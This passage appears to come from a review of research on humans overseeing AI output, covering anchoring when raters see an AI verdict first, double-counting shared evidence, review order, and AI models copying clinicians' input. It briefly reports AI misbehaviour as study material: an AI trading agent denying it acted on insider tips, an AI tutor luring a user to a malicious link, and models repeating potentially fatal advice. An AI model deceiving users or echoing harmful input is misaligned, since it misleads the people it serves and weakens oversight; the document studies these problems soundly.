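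Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the AI gives this patient a 30% chance, and the radiologist's own estimate is 60%. The AI's figure is three times the usual rate, so taken alone it looks like evidence for the condition. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 60% to 67%. But the AI may usually give well over 30% to images that look this suspicious. If so, 30% is weak evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

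Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in these the AI increased their error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it pointed them in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, the direction was right but they could overshoot, and their error rose by 3.2 points.

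The 0.26 probably overstates how much the radiologists undervalued the AI. It measures their response to the AI's evidence taken at face value, but a rational radiologist would discount evidence that overlaps with their own. In the two versions of the model that count only what the AI adds, b is 0.25 or 0.53, depending on how much of the radiologist's own knowledge the model takes into account. Both figures are still well below 1, though these versions fit worse.

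### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues work out when double-counting does enough damage to outweigh the benefit of an AI's advice. The sources in their model are many small, equally reliable cues about some quantity. The human and the AI each average the cues they have, and the overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The human knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent. The expected squared error is then

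1/T + 2λA/T²,

where A is the precision of the AI's average, meaning one divided by its variance, and T is the sum of A, the precision of the human's average and the precision of what anyone would know beforehand. The first term is the error the human would make if the two averages really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

In this example, the reviewer has ten cues, general background knowledge is worth as much as another ten, and two thirds of the AI's cues are among the reviewer's. The table gives the expected squared error, scaled so that someone with only the background knowledge scores 1. The column for a discounted AI uses the radiologists' weight of 0.26 but still doesn't adjust for the overlap.

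| AI's cues | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Both, AI at full weight | Both, AI discounted | Both, combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.467 | 0.438 |

With three cues, a reviewer who gives the AI's advice full weight does slightly worse than they would alone, even though the advice contains new information. Amin and colleagues call this impairment. With nine cues, the reviewer and the AI together do better than either alone (complementarity). With 12, the AI does better without the reviewer (automation).

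The amount of overlap determines which of these regimes occur as the AI improves. If fewer than half of the AI's cues are redundant, even a weak AI helps, and the assisted reviewer does best until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. With an intermediate overlap, all three regimes occur in turn. In the example, the AI starts to help at about seven cues and does better alone beyond about 11. With a high overlap, the assisted reviewer never does best. The reviewer alone does best until the AI becomes more accurate, and then the AI alone does best.

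The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is 1/2 + H/(2(H + P)), where H is the precision of the reviewer's average and P is the precision of the background knowledge. In the example, the boundary is 75%. A better AI doesn't necessarily have less overlap, because an AI that draws more cues at random from the same pool gets new and redundant cues in about the same proportions as a weaker AI does.

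A reviewer who distrusts the AI is partly protected against double-counting. In all three rows of the table, discounting the AI leads to a smaller error than giving it full weight, and with three cues the result is almost ideal. Training people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore backfire if they don't also learn which of its evidence they already have. The protection was incomplete for the radiologists, whose answers still got worse when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

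### Worse decisions, more informative reports

All these comparisons are based on the accuracy of the reviewer's final answer. Underweighting the AI has an advantage if we instead measure what the reviewer's report adds to the AI's verdict.

Take the reviewer from the bell-curve example, who should dissent only if their own evidence against the verdict is worth more than 2.20 in log-odds. With the radiologists' weights, the threshold falls to 0.26 × 2.20 / 0.88, or 0.65. The results for 1,000 cases and an AI that is right 90% of the time are as follows:

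| How the reviewer treats the verdict | AI errors corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Reviewer's accuracy | Information added to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it the correct weight | 6 | 4 | 90.2% | 0.011 bits |
| Uses the radiologists' weights | 46 | 114 | 83.2% | 0.042 bits |
| Ignores it | 70 | 270 | 70.0% | 0.044 bits |

A reviewer who uses the radiologists' weights is seven percentage points less accurate than the rational reviewer, but their report adds about four times as much information. That is nearly as much as a report from someone who ignored the AI completely, and the list of disputes is shorter. An adjudicator would find 46 errors among 160 disputed cases, or one in every 3.5, compared with one in every 4.9 if the reviewer ignored the AI.

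Whether underweighting the AI helps or hurts depends on who makes the final decision. If the reviewer does, underweighting adds 114 errors and removes only 46. If an overseer combines the reviewer's report with the AI's verdict, or sends disputes to an adjudicator, underweighting is useful. Training reviewers to give the AI the correct weight would raise their accuracy, but their reports would lose about three quarters of their information, and the organisation might not notice.

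A reviewer who holds to their own view is useful to an overseer only if their own evidence is informative. The news readers often went against the AI, but their impressions were barely better than chance. In the AI-after arm, the AI was right in 77% of the sequences in which the majority agreed with it and in 70% of those in which the majority disagreed. This small difference could itself be due to chance, because the AI was wrong in only 40 of the 160 sequences. The readers' shared misconceptions also show in their rate of agreement with the AI, which ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story.

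Reviewers also differ in how much they rely on the AI. Suppose a fifth of the reviewers in the running example copy the verdict, as the most AI-reliant type in Lu and colleagues' data would tend to do, and the rest report their own yes-or-no readings. If the overseer can't tell which reviewers copy, the average report adds 0.030 bits instead of 0.044.

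## What happens when people rating AI outputs see an AI's answer first?

Many reviewers now judge the output of AI systems. They mark a chatbot's answer as accurate or inaccurate, choose the better of two replies, or decide whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Developers use these ratings to train and test models and to check automated raters. Jain and colleagues point out that even if AI raters rated all the training data, people might still supply the labels used to train and test those raters, as they do today.

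Copied ratings can do lasting damage because the developer treats them as human evidence. Suppose the checking system wrongly marks every answer about one mixture of household chemicals "safe", and 100 of these answers go to raters who are right 70% of the time on their own. Raters who don't see the verdict mark 70 answers "unsafe" and 30 "safe", so a model trained on their ratings gets noisy but mostly correct labels. Raters who copy the verdict mark all 100 "safe", and the model learns the checking system's mistake from what looks like unanimous human judgement. The next group of raters will see the same mistake if the developer uses that model to give them verdicts.

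In the running example, copied ratings contain a third as many errors as blind ones. But when a model learns from many ratings, independent errors partly cancel out, while a copied error recurs in every case of the same kind. Blind ratings lose this advantage where raters share a misconception.

### A verdict with reasons, or evidence without a verdict

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the agreement among the valid runs.

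Because these parts are separate, the team could show raters some of them and withhold others. They compared ten conditions, one without AI help and nine with different kinds of help. About 72 online workers took part in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI got 60.5% of these right, while individual raters without help did better, at 67.3%.

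Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences the AI got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who were right 61.5% of the time. The aided raters' overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of these sentences. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so neither shows up clearly in overall accuracy.

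Telling raters how confident the AI was didn't solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its full output with a confidence figure still did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the display showed low confidence. Showing the verdict and a confidence figure without reasons also did harm.

Raters shown only the AI's verdict did worse when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the conditions without significant harm, the largest estimated drop was 0.34 in log-odds, close to the significant drop of 0.36 for a verdict with a confidence figure. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that showing a verdict alone is harmless.

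Raters benefited most from seeing only the search results and the selected quotations, without the AI's verdict. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, and this was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy compared with no help. On sentences that the AI judged correctly, they were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% without help. On sentences that it got wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

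The selection of quotations seems to matter, because raters who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as unaided raters. In one example of the AI's output, the sentence is about vitamin C in strawberries. One quotation says an adult needs 40 mg a day, and another says 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only these passages still has to compare the two figures and decide. The passages may also be sound even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why they did no harm when the verdict was wrong.

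If an overseer had 1,000 sentences like the 280, the AI would get 395 of them wrong. In this example, the overseer sends every disagreement between the rater and the AI to an adjudicator.

| What the rater saw | Disagreements | AI errors among them | Share where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 417 | 243 | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 378 | 253 | 67% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 262 | 178 | 68% |

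Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning failed to flag 65 errors that unaided raters would have flagged. But they also raised far fewer false objections, so each objection was more likely to be right. On the information measure used earlier, one rating adds about 0.08 bits to what the overseer knows about whether the AI is right, whether or not the rater saw the full output. If the rater saw only quotations, it adds about 0.14 bits. A fall in the correction rate therefore means that an overseer who relies on disagreement to find errors will miss more of them, but it doesn't by itself show that ratings have become less informative.

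A rater who sees the AI's quotations without its verdict can't copy the verdict, but still depends on the AI, which chose the search terms and the quotations. If a checking system retrieved only reassuring pages about a mixture of household chemicals, a rater could conclude that the mixture is safe without seeing a verdict. The overseer would then be wrong to count the rating as separate evidence. This danger was limited in the fact-checking experiment because raters could do their own online research and software had checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

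Raters in another condition saw two complete AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The arguments didn't help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as a method.

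All of these results concern sentences on which the AI was unsure. Confident errors are a bigger concern for an overseer, and a persuasive explanation might mislead raters more in those cases.

### Paying raters more, and giving them practice

Raters may follow a wrong verdict because checking it takes effort. To test this, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to a full hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. This was a much stronger incentive than the small bonus Beck and colleagues offered.

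The bonus helped unaided raters on the harder sentences, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% where the AI was wrong. But raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus. The estimated drop was 1.11 in log-odds, which takes 67% down to about 40%. The team ran the assisted bonus conditions a week after the unaided one, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives no sign that a bonus eliminates the drop.

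Raters also took longer with every kind of AI help than without it. Part of the extra time must have gone on reading the added text, but the raters still seem to have done more than glance at the verdict.

Practice affected accuracy more than money did. In a later wave with the same pool of workers, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more than the 73.3% that earlier raters achieved with the quotations. Showing practised raters the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, perhaps because they had learned to find similar evidence themselves. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

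The later wave was open to the whole pool, and people could take part in more than one condition. Some of the "unaided" raters had probably worked with the AI's output before, and may have learned from it how to search. If they did, earlier AI help caused part of the practice effect.

The same problem affects the study's best overall result. Accuracy was 91.3% when the team used ratings made with quotations for the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about and the AI's verdict for the rest, compared with the 89.3% reported earlier for unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first experiment, and the assisted ones from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. When the team collected both kinds of rating in the later round, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Much of the apparent benefit of the quotations may therefore have come from practice.

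This means that the results of a test on new recruits can go out of date in an organisation with permanent reviewers. Quotations might help a reviewer in the first month and make no difference a year later. A verdict with reasons could make no difference overall at first and later make the reviewer less accurate.

### Two or three candidate answers

Another way to avoid pushing raters towards one verdict is to show them several possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. The main comparison covers 122 items on which the model was unsure, including puzzles, science questions and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. Three people rated each item without help and three rated it with the suggestions.

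The model's suggestions raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from the 46 items that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that increase could be due to chance.

On those 76 items, raters gave one of the suggested answers 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of overreliance. Raters were right 22% of the time when they adopted a suggestion and 28.9% of the time when they rejected the suggestions. An adopted suggestion could be right because the second suggestion could be correct even if the model's own answer was not.

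This evidence of harm is weak. The correction rate did not fall, and if anything rose. Some of the 61% would have given the same answer without help, and the study doesn't report how many. Those who rejected the suggestions may have known more to begin with. Correct suggestions helped much more than wrong ones, but that is true of any useful advice. The "unaided" raters could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so AI may have influenced some of their answers too.

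The item-by-item analysis gives better examples of people being misled. On 15 of the 191 items in the full low-confidence set, most unaided raters were right, but both suggestions were wrong and so were most assisted raters. Some of these items were tedious, such as long nested true-or-false expressions that a careful person can work out step by step. Seeing a suggested answer apparently led raters to skip the steps.

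Xu and colleagues also noticed that when raters missed a correct suggestion, it was often the second of the two. When Shi and colleagues adapted the method, they put up to three candidates from Sonnet in random order and hid the model's ranking and confidence. The correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, but overall accuracy barely changed because raters did 7.3 percentage points better on the items that Sonnet got right.

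Shi and colleagues give a formula that separates a change in accuracy from a change in dependence. The share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong equals

(human accuracy × AI error rate) − excess joint error.

Excess joint error is how much more often the human and Sonnet are both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. Without help, independent errors would let humans correct Sonnet in 21.7% of cases, but they actually do so in 12.7%, so the excess is 9.0 points. When humans see the candidate answers, the expected share is 21.4% and the actual share is 7.1%, so the excess is 14.3 points. The share of cases corrected therefore falls by 5.6 points, of which the slight drop in accuracy accounts for only 0.3 and greater overlap between the human errors and Sonnet's accounts for 5.3.

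When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a listed candidate seldom chose the right one. Only 11% did on a set of items asking whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and 16% did on a task about which of two replies a user preferred. The candidates were in random order and Sonnet's ranking was hidden, so raters weren't just taking the first option. They may have found Sonnet's explanation for its preferred answer more convincing, or the cases may have misled people and Sonnet in the same way.

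The comparison is only observational, because Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned participants at random. The groups were also small for some tasks. For example, 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings of the 640 agent plans, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the gap between unaided and assisted accuracy on unsafe plans.

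The AI answers used to define an "AI error" also weren't always the ones raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when the team tested it alone, but not when it wrote the candidates. On one of these sets, human accuracy fell by 26.3 points when raters saw the candidates. They were probably following suggestions that were worse than Sonnet's answers with web search.

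Some forms of AI help can exclude human judgement without showing anyone a verdict. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide each item into smaller questions, answer those it had high confidence in, pass the others to people and then combine the answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned the transcript into ten questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 deception items wrong, although the majority of unaided raters had been right on 9 of them.

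### When a model helps to write its own answer key

Many rating tasks have no correct answer apart from what people say. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied such a task with 410 online annotators, who read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes applied to each one. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York and 20 possible themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" under the heading of vaccine hesitancy.

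Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which were listed under the excerpt, listed with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, the groups of five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. The annotators agreed more because they had all seen the same suggestions, although researchers usually take high agreement as a sign that labels are reliable.

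The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list found 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would conclude that data mattered far more to people than the first set suggests.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as the answer key for testing GPT-4. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the labels in the key and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when the team repeated the test with Llama's suggestions. Each model's answers were the same in both tests,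 so the difference in its scores came from the key.

The second key was not necessarily worse. With 20 labels, unaided annotators could easily have overlooked some that applied, and the suggestions may have reminded them. In that case 0.79 would be closer to the truth than 0.47. The test can't show which explanation is right, because a model scores well whether its suggestions were correct or people accepted wrong ones.

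When raters see an AI's answer first, a developer using their ratings to choose between two models can choose the worse one. Suppose raters saw the verdicts of an older AI that is right 90% of the time, and the developer uses their ratings to compare it with a newer AI that is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that raters who don't copy the older AI are right 70% of the time, and that all errors are independent.

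| Ratings copied from the older AI | Score of the older AI | Score of the newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 68% |
| Half | 83% | 77% |
| All | 100% | 86% |

Blind ratings give both systems a score well below their true accuracy, because the developer counts the raters' mistakes against the systems. But the ratings still correctly rank the newer AI above the older one. Once more than one rating in eight is copied from the older AI, the older AI scores higher. The newer AI loses points for correcting the older one's errors, because the answer key now contains those errors.

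The annotators' own reports would not have revealed a problem, since those who saw suggestions mostly reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They also failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators, so they were not obviously careless. The suggestions didn't save time either. In the New York experiment, annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although part of the difference came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. A developer who collects labels this way pays for at least as much human time as before and can no longer use the labels to test the model.

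### A cascade, or only dependence?

In three of the four studies, ratings clearly moved towards the AI's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Xu and colleagues clearly show only that people accept correct suggestions. A second opinion is worth less when it depends on the first in this way, but in an information cascade the rater's own reading would make no difference to the rating.

None of the studies shows a complete cascade, in which all raters copy the visible verdict and never correct it. Among the conditions without a bonus that Jain and colleagues tested, raters in the most harmful one still corrected about 45% of the AI's errors. Groups of annotators rejected 13–19% of GPT-4's suggested labels.

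Some raters may have copied the AI's answer while others relied on their own reading. If a fixed share of the assisted answers in the study by Shi and colleagues were copied from Sonnet, and the rest were as accurate as unaided ones, the lower correction rate implies that 44% were copies, while the higher accuracy on items Sonnet got right implies 31%. The estimates may differ because raters didn't always see the answer Sonnet gave on its own. But even an exact match would not prove a cascade, because raters whose own reading had shifted towards the AI's would produce the same figures.

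The fact-checking experiment has the best evidence on why people followed the AI, and most of it suggests the cause was not a cascade. Raters were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, so by the copying condition they should have kept to their own readings, though they may not have known they were more accurate. A rater who copies the AI because it is usually right needs only its verdict, but wrong verdicts did the most harm when they came with reasons. The estimated drop in log-odds was 0.77 with evidence and reasoning, and at most 0.34 with a verdict alone. A plausible but mistaken argument seems to have changed what raters believed about the sentence, which is closer to anchoring. The bonus failed, which suggests that effort withdrawal was not the main cause.

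The labelling experiment suggests that convenience played a part. GPT-4's labels were equally accurate in every display, yet all five annotators agreed on them most often when the form had already highlighted them. A purely rational annotator would give the same suggestion the same weight wherever it appeared on the screen.

One case from Shi and colleagues resembles a cascade. An AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager about the tips while denying that it had acted on them directly. The answer key labels the message not deceptive because it disclosed the tips. Three unaided raters agreed, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, all called the message deceptive, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the second group had doubts and deferred anyway.

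That may be right, but they picked this item because the assisted raters had got it wrong, and the two groups were different people. The second group could also have become unsure because they had read a good argument on each side. To tell a cascade from a change of mind, a researcher would need to know what the same raters thought of the message before they saw Sonnet's answers, which none of the four studies recorded.

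## Does it help if the human reports first?

By asking reviewers to report first, an overseer can find out what they thought before they saw an AI's verdict. In human-first review, the reviewer records "safe" or "unsafe" before the screen shows the verdict, so they cannot copy it. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, a reviewer who wants to be right does best by recording their private reading.

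The AI's verdict and the reviewer's private reading together contain the same information whichever comes first, but the overseer needs both to combine them. A rational reviewer's report adds no information to the verdict in AI-first review, but adds the full 0.044 bits in human-first review. Human-first review also lets the overseer see all 340 disagreements in 1,000 cases.

### The junior judge speaks first

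*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) traces the idea of having junior members speak first to the Talmud. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, began with the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches, because a junior judge who spoke after the chief might not dare to disagree. Justices of the US Supreme Court used to vote in ascending order of seniority, reportedly for a similar reason. In the running example, the AI corresponds to the senior judge, so by this rule the reviewer should report first.

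Ottaviani and Sørensen examine the rule in a model where experts care only about their reputation. Each expert gets a yes-or-no signal and speaks once, in front of the others, without knowing how good their own judgement is. Employers later learn the truth and judge each expert by whether the report was right. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong expectation infers that the signal is probably wrong. Reporting it would probably hurt their reputation, so the expert pretends to have seen what everyone expected.

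In this model, an expert who is right with probability q reports honestly only if the chance of "safe", given everything said so far, is between 1 − q and q. For the reviewer in the running example, the range is 30% to 70%. It would be the same for someone who only wanted to be right. Reporting first therefore protects the reviewer's private reading only if the chance of "safe" starts within that range.

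Suppose 90% of answers are safe. When a reviewer reports first and reads an answer as unsafe, the odds are still 3.9 to 1 that it is safe, so they record "safe". They also record "safe" for every other answer, so the overseer learns nothing, even though the reviewer had no verdict to copy.

AI-first review works better here. Out of 1,000 answers, the AI marks 180 "unsafe", of which 90 really are. A marked answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the reviewer follows their own reading. They wrongly clear 27 of the unsafe answers and wrongly confirm the alarm on 27 of the safe ones. With the 10 unsafe answers that the AI missed, that makes 64 errors. An overseer with only the AI's verdicts, or with those verdicts and identical "safe" reports, would make 100.

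Ottaviani and Sørensen's results imply that with two experts and a yes-or-no decision, putting the stronger expert first is never worse. In the running example, it is strictly better when between about 79% and 90% of answers are safe. The case for human-first review depends on the overseer being able to do more than choose a label, such as send disputes to an adjudicator. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, another model of two experts with career concerns, also finds that the senior expert should generally speak first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works even better.

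As in AI-first review, an overseer can avoid the problem by asking for a probability instead of a label. A yes-or-no report also works if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm, but not so much worse that the reviewer flags everything.

The best order becomes less obvious when several reviewers can see each other's reports. Suppose safe and unsafe answers are again equally common, and three reviewers all read an answer as unsafe before the AI says "safe". The third reviewer would have reported "unsafe" after the first two whatever their own reading, so the overseer can count only two readings. The AI's verdict outweighs two readings but not three. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in a case like this the AI should go third, after two of the reviewers. The last reviewer then has a reason to use their own reading, because it can decide the outcome. (This assumes that a reviewer whose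 reading exactly cancels the earlier evidence reports it honestly.) They also show that with five or more experts of similar ability, sometimes no order reveals all the useful information.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the predictions and could revise. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. For the correct answers, the team used the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier.

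The final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. Only 7% of the findings were present, so most of this agreement was that a finding was absent. The gap was wider on findings the AI flagged, of which the AI-first group marked 71% as present and the human-first group 65%. For findings that would need immediate care, the figures were almost the same (67% and 65%).

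The flag itself seems to have influenced the AI-first group. These radiologists marked 48% of the findings just above the AI's 60% cutoff as present, but 20% of those just below it. In the human-first group, the figures were 40% and 25%. The human-first radiologists had mostly decided before they saw any flags, so much of their 15-point jump probably has another cause, such as findings above the cutoff being easier to see. The 13-point difference between the two groups' jumps is therefore a better estimate of the early flag's effect than the AI-first group's full 28-point jump.

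Accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first, and the AI alone was right 94% of the time. On findings where the team expected radiologists to agree with each other, the AI-first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Anchoring or copying would produce this pattern, but with so few participants the second difference could easily be chance.

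The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their final answers were therefore almost unaided readings, which is useful to an overseer who wants independent evidence. But the accuracy and agreement rates imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining conflicts, so these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often.

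The extra step didn't noticeably increase reading time. The average time per image was 189 seconds in one group and 191 in the other, although individual radiologists ranged from about one minute to more than six.

Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. In *The principles and limits of algorithm-in-the-loop decision making*, Green and Chen (2019) found that predictions were marginally better when people had to record their own first. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people then relied less on wrong AI advice. A 2021 experiment by Fogliato and different colleagues found no anchoring and no difference in performance. Lu and colleagues' news readers also matched the AI about equally often whether or not they judged the news first.

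### Physicians who changed their minds

Two 2026 studies of medical diagnosis suggest that people don't always defend a recorded answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the human-first group wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted them into the AI, read its response and decided what to change. Two physicians graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

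The AI-first group scored 85% and the human-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Before they saw the AI's response, the human-first physicians had scored 75%. Their score for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

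AI-first cases took an average of 631 seconds, and human-first cases took 688. That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the team excluded six human-first physicians who hadn't always followed the procedure.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tried both orders with 82 difficult endocrinology cases and a medical AI called PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and corrected 35–47% of their initial errors. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, with the first diagnosis right in 48–56% of cases for the physicians who began alone and 45–62% for the others.

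The human-first physicians ended up closer to the AI. The correlation between their final diagnoses and PULSE's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who had PULSE from the start. Either the physician or PULSE, but not both, was right in 6–15% of human-first cases, compared with 12–37% of the others. This is the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. The groups were very small and included physicians with different levels of experience, so the order may not be the cause. A physician who has just finished a diagnosis and has only the AI's answer left to consider may also concentrate on whether to adopt it.

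The size of the AI's lead may explain part of the contrast. PULSE was right in 57% of cases and junior specialists working alone in 35%, whereas the veterinary AI led the radiologists by only about four points. People who expect an AI to be much better than they are have good reason to revise their answers. So even when a reviewer writes a provisional answer first, an overseer can't assume that the final one is independent of the AI's.

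### An AI that copies the reviewer

When the human reports first, their answers can also influence the AI's verdict. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. They suspected from the transcripts that it hadn't, so they compared 58 of its analyses with what human-first physicians had initially written. The AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

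The trial therefore changed two things at once. Human-first physicians gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, but the AI's opinion was also less independent, which may be why these physicians did worse on the diagnosis and next steps. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, some of the physicians who departed from the procedure had pasted in only the case description, so they were the ones who got an independent second opinion.

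Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in simulations based on 61 published hospital cases. They tested eight AI models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. They gave each model the case alone, then with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and both times told it to do its own analysis. The share of simulations in which the AI's list contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. For next steps, it rose from 20% to 54%.

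When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the AI's list was 20 percentage points more likely to include it too. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the clinician had supplied the answer. When the clinician's list left it out, the AI was 5 points less likely to include it on average. This drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost almost 30 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

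The models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues gave them clinician's notes containing next steps that an inexperienced physician might plausibly suggest, and had experts rate how much harm each step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. A physician could easily take the repetition as confirmation. Telling three newer models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to bad input and kept the benefit of good input.

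Even partial copying can make agreement worthless as evidence. Suppose the AI in the running example sees the reviewer's report and repeats it in half of all cases. The two then agree on 830 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who thinks the judgements are independent will expect 95% of these shared verdicts to be right, but only 80% are. The AI's own accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the number of disputes an adjudicator could examine falls from 340 to 170. To prevent this, the AI has to commit to a verdict based on the case alone before it receives the reviewer's report.

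### Answers people defend and answers they don't mean

If reviewers have the final say, their reluctance to revise can greatly limit how much the AI improves accuracy. Suppose reviewers in the running example adopt the AI's verdict in only 5% of conflicts, as the veterinary radiologists did. They would change their answer in 17 of 340 conflicts, and their accuracy would rise only from 70% to 71%, far below the AI's 90%. Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research on why reversals are hard. People don't like to discard work they have already done, they favour evidence for what they already believe, and they regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

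If an overseer combines the reviewer's first report with the AI's verdict, the reviewer's stubbornness does much less harm, and so does underweighting the AI. Human-first review therefore works much better in that arrangement than when the reviewer makes the decision.

The opposite risk is that reviewers don't take the first report seriously. A reviewer who knows that a 90% accurate verdict is coming, and that only their final answer counts, has no reason to look at the case first. They can file "safe" as their first report without reading the case, then wait for the verdict and change their answer if necessary.

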